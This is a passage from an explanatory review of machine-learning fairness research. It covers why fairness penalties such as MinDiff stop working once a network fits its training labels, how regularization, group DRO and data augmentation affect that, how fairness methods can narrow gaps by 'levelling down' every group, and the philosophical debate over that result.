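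In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the network can match every label, using two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Waterbirds is an artificial dataset with 4,795 training images, made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, and the background serves as the protected attribute. CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities. The task was to recognize blond hair, and the groups were men and women. About 15% of the people are blond, and only 6% of the blond people are men. Blond men therefore make up less than 1% of the photographs, so a classifier can miss half of them with almost no effect on its overall accuracy.

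For each dataset, Veldanda and colleagues trained networks of many sizes to find the critical width, at which a network first fits the whole training set. The critical width was 400 random features for Waterbirds and 11 channels in the first block for CelebA. They then trained the networks again with MinDiff, using λ of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. On Waterbirds, MinDiff substantially reduced the gap in false negative rates for networks below the critical width and had no effect on larger ones. The table gives the CelebA results on test images for λ = 1.5, averaged over ten runs.

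| Width | Fits all training labels? | Error without MinDiff | Error with MinDiff | Gap without MinDiff | Gap with MinDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | no | 4.7% | 5.5% | 48.8% | 37.1% |
| 7 | no | 5.1% | 5.5% | 47.4% | 43.1% |
| 9 | no | 5.3% | 5.5% | 44.8% | 42.4% |
| 13 | yes | 5.5% | 5.7% | 42.8% | 43.1% |
| 19 | yes | 5.4% | 5.5% | 44.0% | 41.3% |
| 55 | yes | 5.0% | 5.5% | 44.1% | 41.9% |
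| 64 | yes | 5.0% | 5.4% | 42.5% | 41.6% |

At width 5 the gap fell by almost 12 points, though the margin of error on the reduced gap was nearly six points either way. At width 64 it fell by one point, which is within the margin of error. The contrast is less clear in the middle of the table, where widths 9 and 19 improved by similar amounts. Taking the best of the three values of λ for each width gives a more regular pattern, with reductions of 11.7, 7.1 and 3.9 points below the critical width and between 0.6 and 2.6 points above it. Even the best network in the table missed blond men far more often than blond women.

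The training record is stronger evidence for the explanation. In a network large enough to fit the labels, the prediction loss and the gap on the training set both reached zero after about 20,000 of the 48,000 steps, so MinDiff had no gap left to reduce for the rest of the run. Veldanda and colleagues call this network's perfect training score an "illusion of fairness". In a smaller network, the training gap stayed above zero, so the penalty continued to act.

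### Keeping the loss above zero

If the penalty disappears because the network fits its labels, preventing the fit should restore it. Veldanda and colleagues tried several ways to do this, including weight decay, which discourages a close fit, and early stopping, which ends training once the validation loss has risen for some time.

Flooding, a method from 2020, sets a floor b under the prediction loss by replacing it with

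|prediction loss − b| + b

When the prediction loss is above b, this objective equals the ordinary loss. Below b, the objective rises as the prediction loss falls, so the algorithm adjusts the weights until the prediction loss rises back to b. With b = 0.1, the network typically gives the correct answer a score of about 0.9, so scores can still differ between the groups.

To compare the methods, Veldanda and colleagues used the validation set to choose separate thresholds for men and women that kept the gap within 10 points, then measured the error on the test set.

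| Training on CelebA (λ = 1.5 with MinDiff) | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No MinDiff | 5.92% | 6.51% | 5.76% |
| MinDiff alone | 6.36% | 6.54% | 6.07% |
| MinDiff, weight decay of 0.001 | 5.82% | 6.53% | 5.08% |
| MinDiff, weight decay of 0.1 | 6.15% | 5.82% | 6.57% |
| MinDiff, early stopping | 6.37% | 5.63% | 4.70% |
| MinDiff, flooding at 0.05 | 6.28% | 6.30% | 5.49% |
| MinDiff, flooding at 0.1 | 6.30% | 5.25% | 4.67% |

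At width 64, MinDiff alone was slightly worse than no MinDiff. Flooding and early stopping each cut the error by more than a percentage point, and the difference between them is too small to be meaningful. Stronger weight decay helped at width 19 but hurt at width 64, while weaker weight decay made almost no difference at width 19 and helped at width 64. Early stopping depended on monitoring the right metric. Stopping when the combined loss, including the penalty, rose gave an error of 6.80% at width 64.

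The ranking changed on Waterbirds, where early stopping and weight decay gave the best results and flooding helped only a little. Veldanda and colleagues conclude that no single method is best for every dataset and network size, so a developer has to try several.

The CelebA comparison does not include early stopping or flooding without MinDiff, so some of the improvement could come from the regularization alone. Another result suggests that MinDiff contributed. With early stopping at width 64, raising λ from 0.5 to 1.0 and then to 1.5 lowered the error from 5.45% to 4.79% and then to 4.70%. Without early stopping, raising λ did not lower the error.

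### The same failure when training for the worst group

Another approach does without a penalty on differences. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimize the largest of (loss in group 1, loss in group 2, …)

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples, so it can leave a small group with a high loss. Group DRO minimizes the largest group loss instead, which protects small groups as long as some group still has a substantial loss. When a network fits every training label, every group's loss is close to zero, so ordinary training and group DRO have the same solutions.

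Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found this problem in Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They defined groups by label and attribute together, so in CelebA blond men were one group and dark-haired men another. For blond men, accuracy equals the true positive rate. The smallest groups had 56 training examples in Waterbirds, 1,387 in CelebA and 1,521 in MultiNLI. With standard settings, both kinds of training gave at least 99% training accuracy on the worst group. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

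| Dataset | Standard settings: ordinary training | Standard settings: group DRO | Early stopping: ordinary training | Early stopping: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

On CelebA, group DRO made no difference until Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, and then it more than doubled accuracy on the worst group. Average accuracy was one to three points lower than with ordinary training stopped early. Much stronger weight decay had a similar effect on the two image datasets but did not help on MultiNLI.

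Under ordinary training, early stopping alone made the worst group's accuracy much lower on both image sets, because a network that cannot fit every group loses accuracy on the smallest first. Regularization works here because it forces a trade-off between groups, which group DRO can then make in favour of the worst-off group.

Waterbirds is an exception to this simple account, because Group DRO gained 17 points there under standard settings even though both networks had fitted every training label. Many different sets of weights fit the same labels, and a method that concentrates on the weaker groups early in training may well lead the network to a better set. That early effect can last after the loss has vanished and can no longer improve the network.

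Regularization did not fully equalize the groups. With strong weight decay on Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group and by 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n to each group's loss during training, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the developer tunes. This term does not shrink as the network fits its labels, so training continues to prioritize small groups.

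### Penalties that work only on the training set

A penalty can also stay active throughout training and still fail on new people. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues trained face recognition networks on 9,177 people from CelebA and penalized the difference in loss between men and women. The penalty made the training results more equal but greatly reduced training accuracy. The accuracy gap hardly changed on people who weren't in the training data. Cherepanova and colleagues suggest that the networks had overfitted to the fairness objective, much as a network can overfit to its labels. They also report that several penalties widened the gap between the sexes in chest X-ray diagnosis.

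In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025), Laakom, Chen and colleagues measured this effect as the gap on new data minus the gap on the training data. They trained neural networks on the COMPAS records and on census data, with and without fairness penalties. On COMPAS, every method they tried had a larger gap on new data than on the training data, especially when there were few training examples. Some penalties doubled this difference compared with ordinary training.

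Even a penalty that never vanishes, such as one for demographic parity, does not guarantee fairness on new data. When Laakom and colleagues used one such penalty with 250 training examples from COMPAS, an average difference of 5.6 points remained between men's and women's scores on test data. With 2,500 examples, the difference was 2.6 points. They also proved an upper limit on the discrepancy, which is lowest for a given amount of data when the groups are the same size. They therefore tried drawing half of every training batch from each group, which reduced the difference with 2,500 examples from 2.6 points to 0.3. For equalized odds, the corresponding limit depends on the smallest combination of group and label, such as women who reoffended, which may contain very few people.

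### Fine-tuned, pretrained and prompted models

Developers now build most text classifiers by fine-tuning a language model, which means taking a model already trained on a large body of text and training it further on labelled examples of one task. Fine-tuned models can easily reach zero training error. Sagawa and colleagues used BERT, an early language model, for MultiNLI, and it matched 99.9% of the 206,175 training labels. A classifier that detects biased text, from *Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models* (2025), had a training loss of about 0.006 after five passes through its data. That corresponds to a typical score of 0.994 for the correct answer, which would leave an equal opportunity penalty almost nothing to act on.

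Many developers fine-tune for only a few passes over the training data, because average accuracy soon levels off. This is a form of early stopping, and it may let a fairness penalty keep affecting training even when nobody stopped early for that reason.

The number of training examples also matters. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) trained classifiers to predict income from a language model's embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing text. Each embedding had 4,096 numbers and the training set had 2,000 people, so even a simple linear classifier had more weights than examples. Fairness methods, including MinDiff, generally balanced accuracy and fairness better when they used only four numbers summarizing the model's own guesses about each person's income and sex. Xian and colleagues attribute the difference largely to overfitting. With much more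 data, the embeddings worked better. Their score combines accuracy and fairness, so it does not separate overfitting on fairness from overfitting on accuracy.

By contrast, *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (Atwood, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) used 405,130 online comments to train a classifier that detects toxic language. The classifier was a logistic regression on the embeddings of PaLM 2, a Google language model, and had far too few weights to memorize that many labels. Without a penalty, its false positive rate was 2.24 times as high for comments mentioning Muslims as for comments mentioning Christians. MinDiff made the rates more equal without much loss of performance, as expected of a classifier that still makes mistakes on its training set.

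Recent work on larger fine-tuned models fits the older findings, but much of the evidence is indirect. *STaR-DRO* (2026) applies a variant of group DRO to a Llama model with about three billion weights. Making weight decay ten times stronger lowered the validation loss in all nine groups of examples and narrowed the range between the best and worst group from 0.12 to 0.08. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) found that fine-tuning an image-text model for fairness on one attribute did not necessarily give the best results for it, but did not trace this to a vanishing penalty. These experiments, and those of Laakom and Xian, support the general claim that fairness in training often fails to carry over to new data. None of them repeats the more specific test by Veldanda and colleagues, who varied a network's size across the point of zero training error and saw the penalty disappear.

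A fairness penalty should still have an effect during pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. The model typically goes through most of its corpus only about once, so it is nearly always predicting text it has not had a chance to memorize. It could not reach zero loss anyway, because the same words can be followed by different text.

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports the nearest test of this idea. It describes a model for tabular data that was pretrained with a fairness loss on a stream of sampled tasks. On ten real tasks, this model became fairer than a model pretrained without that loss early in pretraining, and it stayed fairer to the end. The fairer model also had an extra encoder and some other changes, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

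People can also use a language model as a classifier without any task training, by describing the task in a prompt. There is then no training set on which the model could get a misleadingly perfect score, and no training run to which a developer could add MinDiff. When Atwood and colleagues asked PaLM 2 whether comments were toxic, its false positive rate was 1.89 times as high for comments mentioning Muslims as for those mentioning Christians. Asking the model to be fair lowered this ratio only to about 1.4 and reduced performance somewhat.

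Those rates still depend on labels. Atwood and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if any of its human raters had called it toxic, so a false positive is a comment that the model flagged but no rater called toxic. If some raters were quicker to call harmless comments toxic when they were about Muslims, the model could flag those comments too, and none would count as false positives.

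## Differences between groups on unseen data, and scores that improve by making every group worse

A network that has memorized its training set still makes mistakes on new people, and may make more in one group than another. Zietlow and colleagues derived the source of this difference, then tested seven published fairness methods on photographs. Most of the methods narrowed the gap between the groups but made the classifier less accurate for both.

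### Three parts of a group's error

Take a single photograph and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person has blond hair. Annotators may disagree about the answer. Suppose also that a developer could train the same kind of network many times, each time on a different training set of the same size. The best answer is the one most annotators give, and the main prediction is the one most of the networks give. Three quantities then describe the possible errors:

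- Label noise, N, is the share of annotators who disagree with the best answer.
- Fitting error, B, is 0 if the main prediction matches the best answer and 1 if it doesn't.
- Variance, V, is the share of networks that disagree with the main prediction.

Statisticians usually call fitting error "bias", which in this sense has nothing to do with prejudice or with label bias.

Let q be the share of networks that give the best answer. A randomly chosen network contradicts a randomly chosen annotator when exactly one of them gives the best answer, so the expected error is

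error = (1 − q)(1 − N) + qN = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)N

If most networks give the best answer, then B = 0 and 1 − q = V. If most give the other answer, then B = 1, V = q and 1 − q = B − V. One formula covers both situations:

error = c₁N + B + c₂V

Here c₁ is 2q − 1, and c₂ is 1 if the main prediction is right and −1 if it is wrong. For example, if 10% of annotators disagree with the best answer and 80% of networks give that answer, the expected error is 0.6 × 10% + 0 + 20% = 26%.

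Pedro Domingos published a general version of this formula in 2000. Zietlow and colleagues apply it to fairness by averaging each term over all the people in a group. If N_A, B_A and V_A are group A's averages, with the factors c₁ and c₂ included, the expected difference in error between the groups is

fairness violation = |(N_A + B_A + V_A) − (N_B + B_B + V_B)|

When the averages cover only people with positive labels, the error is a false negative rate and the fairness violation is the equal opportunity gap.

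### Why the training set stops being informative

A simple model makes many mistakes because it cannot fit the data well, and it makes similar mistakes whichever training set is used. Noise and fitting error are therefore much larger than variance. Both noise and fitting error show up as errors on the training set, so the gap between groups on that set is a good estimate of the gap on new people.

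A network with zero training error has almost no fitting error, according to Zietlow and colleagues, and most image datasets have no measurable noise. The formula then reduces to |V_A − V_B|, the difference between the groups in how much the network's performance worsens on new photographs. The invented numbers below illustrate what this means for a developer.

| | Training error, A | Training error, B | Training gap | Test error, A | Test error, B | Test gap |
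|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 20% | 30% | 10 points | 21% | 32% | 11 points |
| Network | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 5% | 15% | 10 points |

Suppose the developer adjusts the simple model until its training error is 25% in both groups. If the extra errors on test data stay at one and two points, the test errors will be 26% and 27%, and the gap will fall from 11 points to one. Equalizing training errors can't reduce the network's test gap, because its training errors are already equal. That gap comes entirely from the extra errors on new data, which are 5 points for one group and 15 for the other.

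The network also performs far better than the simple model on both groups, but the gap between groups is only one point smaller. A developer who looked only at the gap would hardly notice the improvement.

Zero training error does not strictly imply that B is zero, which weakens the derivation. B concerns new photographs, and networks that fit their training sets perfectly can still make the same mistake on a new one. If most networks fail to recognize a particular blond man as blond, the formula counts this as fitting error, not variance. The practical conclusion still holds, because the training errors are zero in both groups however the test errors are classified, so only held-out data can reveal the gap.

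### Photographs with one label each

The claim that noise is zero depends on how people build datasets. CelebA has one label per photograph for each characteristic. Other projects collect several labels and keep the most common, so a picture that two people call a cat and one calls a dog is labeled a cat. The finished dataset contains no disagreement about any image, so the noise, N, is zero. Zietlow and colleagues call this point key to their argument and accept that methods might improve fairness without held-out data if datasets kept conflicting labels.

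Suppose three annotators label every photograph and the dataset keeps all three labels. One annotator disagrees with the other two on 6% of the photographs in group A and 30% of those in group B. No classifier can match all three labels on these photographs, so even one that always gives the majority label has a training error of 2% in group A and 10% in group B. A fairness penalty would then have a gap of eight percentage points in training error to act on, however large the network.

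It could not use that gap to make the network more accurate for group B, because the majority answer already gives the fewest errors. Equal accuracy would therefore require extra mistakes in group A. To satisfy equal opportunity, the network could instead answer "yes" to more of group B's disputed photographs, which would lower the group's false negative rate and raise its false positive rate.

Keeping only the majority label hides disagreement among annotators but doesn't show that the majority was right. If most annotators misjudge the same kind of person in group B, the recorded label is wrong, and a network that reproduces it has no error in any of the decomposition's three terms. The decomposition cannot detect label bias because it measures every error against the recorded labels.

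### How worse answers narrow a gap

Methods that ignore held-out data have no information about which group will have more errors on unseen data. Many papers nevertheless report that such methods improve equal opportunity on test data. Zietlow and colleagues point out that a classifier can improve equal opportunity by performing worse.

Like the classifier that hires everybody, one that tosses a coin has no equal opportunity gap, because its true positive rate is 50% in every group. Any classifier can move towards the coin. If a developer replaces a random fraction r of its answers with coin tosses, each group's true positive rate becomes

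new rate = (1 − r) × old rate + r/2

Suppose a random fraction r of a classifier's answers is replaced with fair coin flips. A group's true positive rate t then becomes (1 − r)t + r/2. The term r/2 is the same for both groups, so the gap between them shrinks to (1 − r) times its old size. For example, replacing half the answers changes rates of 95% and 85% to 72.5% and 67.5%. This halves the gap, but the classifier now misses far more positive cases in both groups. False positive rates follow the same formula, so the classifier also comes closer to equalized odds.

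Some steps in training may unintentionally have an effect similar to adding coin tosses. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that fairness penalties may add noise to the gradient and that unsuitable synthetic photographs may interfere with the network's training. They did not isolate these causes in their experiments.

Levelling down means narrowing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. The classifier in the coin example is worse, because both groups lose. Economists call such a result Pareto inefficient, meaning that some available alternative is better for at least one group and worse for none. Papers on fairness usually report overall accuracy and the equal opportunity gap, and treat a loss of accuracy as necessary to help the disadvantaged group, but those two figures don't show whether that group gained anything.

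### Seven methods on CelebA

Zietlow and colleagues compared published methods on CelebA, with men and women as the groups. They used 13 labels, such as "smiling", "eyeglasses" and "gray hair", that earlier researchers had judged equally reliable for both sexes. Each method's baseline was the same kind of network trained without any attempt at fairness. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, averaged over the 13 labels. "Worst group" means whichever sex had the lower figure.

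| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Best-group accuracy | Worst-group true positive rate | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More weight on under-represented examples | −0.46 | −0.31 | +2.65 | −7.53 |
| Predicting the label and sex jointly | −0.13 | +0.03 | −2.03 | −0.12 |
| Separate output layers for men and women | −0.59 | −0.62 | +8.96 | −5.64 |
| Adversarial training to hide sex from the classifier | −1.44 | −0.51 | −16.37 | +3.67 |
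| Synthetic photographs from an earlier method | −0.29 | −0.43 | −0.09 | −3.43 |
| Squared penalty on the difference in average scores | −2.28 | −0.04 | −9.00 | −8.77 |
| FairMixup, which trains on blends of the two groups | −5.08 | −3.43 | −28.65 | −4.39 |

All seven methods lowered worst-group accuracy, while six narrowed the equal opportunity gap. In the clearest case, the squared penalty reduced the gap from 12.5 points to 3.8 by lowering the true positive rate from 73.9% to 56.1% in the better-off group and from 61.3% to 52.3% in the other. When Zietlow and colleagues made the penalty stronger, the gap kept shrinking and worst-group accuracy kept falling.

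Two of the methods, extra weights and separate output layers, raised the true positive rate for the worse-off group, which is what equal opportunity is meant to achieve, but they also produced more false positives. That trade-off could be worthwhile in a screening test for a serious disease. The evidence that fairness methods harm every group is therefore stronger for accuracy than for true positive rates.

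Under the squared penalty, the better-off group lost more of its true positive rate, but the worse-off group lost more accuracy, so the accuracy gap widened from 4.3 points to 6.6. Some of the other changes in accuracy are under half a point, which is too small to rank the methods by. Zietlow and colleagues reported each network at the point in training where its worst-group accuracy on held-out photographs peaked, which slightly inflates every method's results.

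### More varied training photographs

If the gap comes from errors on new photographs, a network needs training data that prepares it better for them. Zietlow and colleagues produced extra photographs with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of numbers into a realistic image. Their GAN can also find the list for an existing photograph.

g-SMOTE starts from a photograph of someone wearing glasses and looks for others with the same label and similar lists of numbers representing them in the GAN. It picks a few of these at random, usually three, and chooses a random point in the space between their lists and the original's. The GAN turns that point into a new face, which is also labelled "eyeglasses". The method assumes that every face generated from that space would be wearing glasses. An adaptive version checks the network's accuracy on held-out photographs after each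 training step and generates new examples for whichever group has the lowest accuracy.

Of the methods compared, only g-SMOTE and its adaptive version raised worst-group accuracy on the 13 labels, by 0.21 and 0.22 points respectively. But they also widened the equal opportunity gap by 2.6 and 1.7 points and lowered the worst group's true positive rate by 3.0 and 1.6 points, so the networks missed more of that group's positive cases even though they became more accurate for it overall.

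Zietlow and colleagues ran further experiments on 32 labels. They used either two groups, men and women, or four, which also separated people with the labelled characteristic from people without it.

| Groups and training set | Method | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, 10,000 photographs | Baseline | 89.41% | 85.68% | 23.18 |
| | Adaptive g-SMOTE | 89.57% | 85.93% | 25.00 |
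| Four groups, 10,000 photographs | Baseline | 85.65% | 62.16% | 19.41 |
| | Adaptive g-SMOTE | 84.91% | 64.36% | 13.25 |
| Four groups, 160,000 photographs | Baseline | 87.37% | 61.74% | 21.99 |
| | g-SMOTE | 87.27% | 61.84% | 21.91 |
| | Adaptive g-SMOTE | 85.77% | 68.06% | 12.27 |

With two groups, worst-group accuracy rose by only a quarter of a percentage point, but it rose for 28 of the 32 labels and fell for two. This improvement would count as less fair under equal opportunity.

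Using four groups gave a different result because everyone in a group had the same label. Accuracy for a group such as "men with blond hair" is therefore the true positive rate for men, so raising the lowest group accuracy tends to narrow the equal opportunity gap as well. With 160,000 photographs, adaptive g-SMOTE made a real trade-off between groups, adding 6.3 points to worst-group accuracy and taking 1.6 points off overall accuracy. Generating more photographs without targeting the weakest group achieved almost nothing.

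RandAugment, which applies random distortions such as rotations and colour changes to existing photographs, is much simpler than the GAN-based g-SMOTE and improved worst-group accuracy more. With men and women as the groups, it raised that accuracy on the 13 labels from 89.15% to 90.17%. g-SMOTE alone reached 89.63%, and the two together reached 90.33%.

### Newer benchmarks

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, repeated this kind of comparison on a larger scale. They tested 13 methods on seven image datasets, tuned each method separately and spent over 10,000 hours of computing time on graphics processors. Their baseline was also carefully tuned, unlike those in many earlier papers. One of the methods did not work on one dataset, which left 90 combinations. On test data, the methods

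- improved performance for both groups in 29 combinations,
- helped the worse-off group at the other's expense in 9,
- helped the better-off group at the other's expense in 13, and
- made both groups worse off in 39.

Harm to both groups, which Zietlow and colleagues had described four years earlier, was therefore the most common outcome. Many of the losses were small. One of the larger ones came from a penalty method on HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion photographs, where the task was to recognize malignant lesions in younger and older patients. Tan and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a malignant lesion a higher score than a harmless one. The penalty raised the equalized odds score from 86.8 to 98.2 out of 100, but it lowered the AUC from 88.4% to 85.0% overall and from 84.7% to 82.6% for the worse-off age group.

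RandAugment was the only method that never harmed a group on any of the seven datasets. Tan and colleagues credit it with improving both accuracy and fairness, but their figures show that the performance gap between groups widened slightly on five of the datasets, because both groups gained but the better-off group gained more.

They also advise against relying on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on mismatched backgrounds. Many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on it, but this was harder on datasets with socially meaningful groups.

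Large models that answer questions about images still have this problem. Tan and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from 2025 with 72 billion weights, whether people in CelebA photos had wavy hair. Its accuracy gap between men and women was 4.7 points, smaller than the 6.8 points of an ordinary network trained for the task. But it was 66% accurate for the worse-off group, compared with 84% for the ordinary network. Size alone did not help much either. A Llama model with 90 billion weights was 1.5 points more accurate on average than one with 11 billion, but its average gap was a point wider.

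*Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) studies networks that outline the heart in magnetic resonance scans. These networks are less accurate for Black patients than for White patients. Some experiments combined several mitigation methods, which improved results for Black patients but worsened them for White patients. Cropping the scans before training improved results for both groups and narrowed the gap.

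Results for tabular data are harder to interpret. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight fairness methods on 44 tasks, such as predicting income or reoffending. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose substantially in 22% to 88% of tasks, and the advantaged group's fell substantially in 25% to 63%. They call this pattern zero-sum and contrast it with levelling down in images. The pattern fits the decomposition, because models for tabular data usually have training errors that a fairness method can move from one group to another.

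Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found levelling down in tabular data too. The study used logistic regression, a simple model, on US census survey data, then set a separate decision threshold for each group to satisfy equalized odds. Accuracy fell by 13.3 points both overall and in the worst-off combination of race and sex. Balanced accuracy, which gives positive and negative labels equal weight, fell by 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points in the worst-off group. Tomar explains that equalized odds forces every group down to error rates achievable for the group whose labels are hardest to predict. Levelling down can therefore result from the criterion itself as well as from memorization.

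These two findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues counted positive decisions, while Tomar counted correct ones. A method can give more loans to one group and fewer to another while making more mistakes about both. An auditor could easily avoid most of the losses Tomar measured by requiring accuracy to stay within one point of the baseline. Only 1.7% of the cases where the thresholds narrowed a race or sex gap met that limit.

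*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result for simple fairness penalties. On all three of its datasets, the penalties produced Pareto-inefficient models, meaning another model could have had a lower loss for some groups without a higher loss for any.

### The objection to levelling down

Philosophers argued about levelling down long before anyone measured it in classifiers. Derek Parfit named the "Levelling Down Objection" in a 1991 lecture, although the philosopher Temkin notes that critics of egalitarianism had used the argument for much longer. The objection is to the view that equality is good in itself. Suppose a hospital's software detects 95% of cancers in group A and 85% in group B, and an update reduces both figures to 80%. The groups are now equal, but the software misses more cancers in both. Critics find it hard to identify anything the update improved,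 although it must have improved something if equality is good in itself.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) apply this objection to machine learning, as several earlier papers on algorithmic fairness had done. They argue that researchers measure fairness only by the size of the gap between groups, and so accept changes that help nobody. Besides lowering accuracy, these changes can expose a group to stigma and resentment if it learns that it is the reason for everyone's worse service. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell do not claim that levelling down is always wrong. They object that researchers rarely collect the evidence that could justify it, starting with separate results for each group before and after the change.

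Most egalitarians reply that equality is one value among several. They can say that the update made the hospital more equal, and to that extent better, but that the missed cancers matter far more. *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) calls this the standard response to the charge that egalitarians must sometimes recommend levelling down, and argues that the response is inadequate. *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality* (Gustafsson 2020) argues that the objection still has force against people who hold several values. Under one way of measuring inequality, the objection leaves very little weight for equality.

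Another reply is that inequality can be bad for different reasons. O'Neill argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that how far egalitarian principles reach depends on which of these reasons apply. Unequal error rates may matter because they show that an institution took less care over one group. If so, the complaint is about how the institution treated people, and making the software worse for everyone does not answer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* draws a related distinction between comparative complaints, which are about treatment relative to other people, and non-comparative ones. A patient whose cancer the software missed has a non-comparative complaint, even if the software misses cancers at the same rate in every group.

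The stakes also depend on whether people compete for the positive decision. Correctly diagnosing one patient does not normally prevent a correct diagnosis for another, so the hospital's update harms patients without helping any others. But if an employer with 50 vacancies uses a classifier that accepts fewer people from group A, places open up for group B, so a lower true positive rate in A may directly help someone else.

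In online advertising, a system meant to share opportunities more evenly can still level down. Under a legal settlement, Meta adjusts the delivery of some advertisements so that the audience is close to a target mix of groups. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that, in tests with real advertisements, Meta's system reduced the differences that the settlement measures but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the advertisements for opportunities. The settlement did not require Meta to keep total views from falling.

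### Minimum rates

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose "levelling up" instead. A developer sets a minimum acceptable rate, k, and looks for the most accurate classifier that reaches it in every group:

TPR in group A ≥ k and TPR in group B ≥ k

With k at 90%, the hospital's original software passes for group A and falls five points short for group B. The developer has to improve detection in group B, perhaps by collecting more scans or accepting more false alarms, because detecting fewer cancers in group A would not help the software pass.

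Someone has to choose both k and the rate it applies to. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that "levelling up" does not specify what should be above the minimum, just as egalitarianism does not specify what should be equal. The choice matters because software that reports cancer in every scan has a true positive rate of 100% and passes any minimum for that rate. A usable rule would also have to limit false positives. The paper warns that minimums can also be levelled down if developers turn them back into a demand for parity. If a rule requires equal shares of each group to be above some threshold, developers can satisfy it by lowering the share in every group.

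Minimum rates also permit large inequalities. Detection rates of 99% for group A and 90% for group B both pass, although the software misses ten times as large a share of cancers in group B. An egalitarian can reasonably object if the hospital could have spent its effort on group B instead.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a rule that requires equal benefits across groups and also sets a baseline for each group below which its benefits may not fall, which makes levelling down impossible. Tan and colleagues use a similar "no harm" condition, which requires every group's error to be no higher than under ordinary training.

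Chen and colleagues applied a bias mitigation method only to the disadvantaged group. That group received more positive decisions, and the advantaged group's decisions stayed the same. The overall selection rate was on average one percentage point higher than when they applied the method to everyone. This approach works only where an institution can make more positive decisions.

A no-harm condition protects a group's existing advantages, including undeserved ones. Suppose the managers in the hiring example labelled ten unqualified applicants in group A "hire", and ordinary training produced a classifier that accepted them. Rejecting those applicants would lower group A's accuracy against the labels and so count as harm.

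### What worst-group accuracy can and cannot detect

Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a classifier by worst-group accuracy. Training to maximize this accuracy is called min-max fairness, because it minimizes the highest error rate of any group. They also recommend collecting more data for the group that does worst on held-out data, and repeating this as the worst-performing group changes.

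The methods in the CelebA table that score well on the equal opportunity gap do poorly on worst-group accuracy, which always falls when a classifier becomes less accurate for every group. But worst-group accuracy can stay the same if only the better-off group loses accuracy. If that group falls from 95% to 86% while the other stays at 85%, worst-group accuracy is still 85%. A developer has no reason to make such a change, but a method may cause it by accident, so the results for the other groups still matter.

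*Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) uses a measure that covers more of these cases. It ranks the groups from worst to best under the baseline and counts how many in a row a new method improves, starting with the worst. The score is zero if the worst-off group doesn't gain, and it reaches its maximum only if every group does. The paper also reports the worst group's true positive rate with the false positive rate held at one in a thousand. This prevents a classifier from scoring well by answering "yes" to everyone, the problem Zietlow and colleagues gave as their reason for preferring accuracy to true positive rates.

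The worst score among many groups is also unreliable when the groups are small. Tomar looked at combinations of race and sex, typically with about 160 people each in the test data. When equalized odds thresholds made some combination worse off, the worst-off combination changed in 73% of cases, but rerunning the baseline with a different random seed changed it 58% of the time. Two classifiers can also have the same worst-group accuracy but do worst on different groups, so a report should name the group.

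None of this helps if the labels are biased. In the hiring example, the label copier has a worst-group accuracy of 100% and meets any minimum true positive rate. The qualification classifier, which hires exactly the qualified people, has a worst-group accuracy of only 80%. Dividing the groups by label widens the gap. The qualification classifier agrees with only 50 of the 70 "reject" labels in group B, so its worst-group accuracy drops to 71%.

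A network is more likely to learn such errors when it can easily tell the groups apart. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes medical imaging experiments in which researchers changed a random 25% of one group's positive labels to negative, as if doctors had missed those cases. Performance for the mislabelled group fell when the groups were easy to distinguish. When the images contained little information about group membership, the networks mostly recovered, because they applied what they had learned from the other group's correct labels. If the test labels had the same errors, though, a network that had learned them would tend to have higher measured accuracy in that group than one that had not.

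Collecting more data for the group with the worst results can then reinforce the bias. If a developer measured the qualification classifier against the managers' labels, it would appear to serve group B worst. Adaptive sampling would add more examples from group B, including qualified people labelled "reject", and further training would push the classifier towards rejecting such people.

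## Using held-out data to equalize error rates

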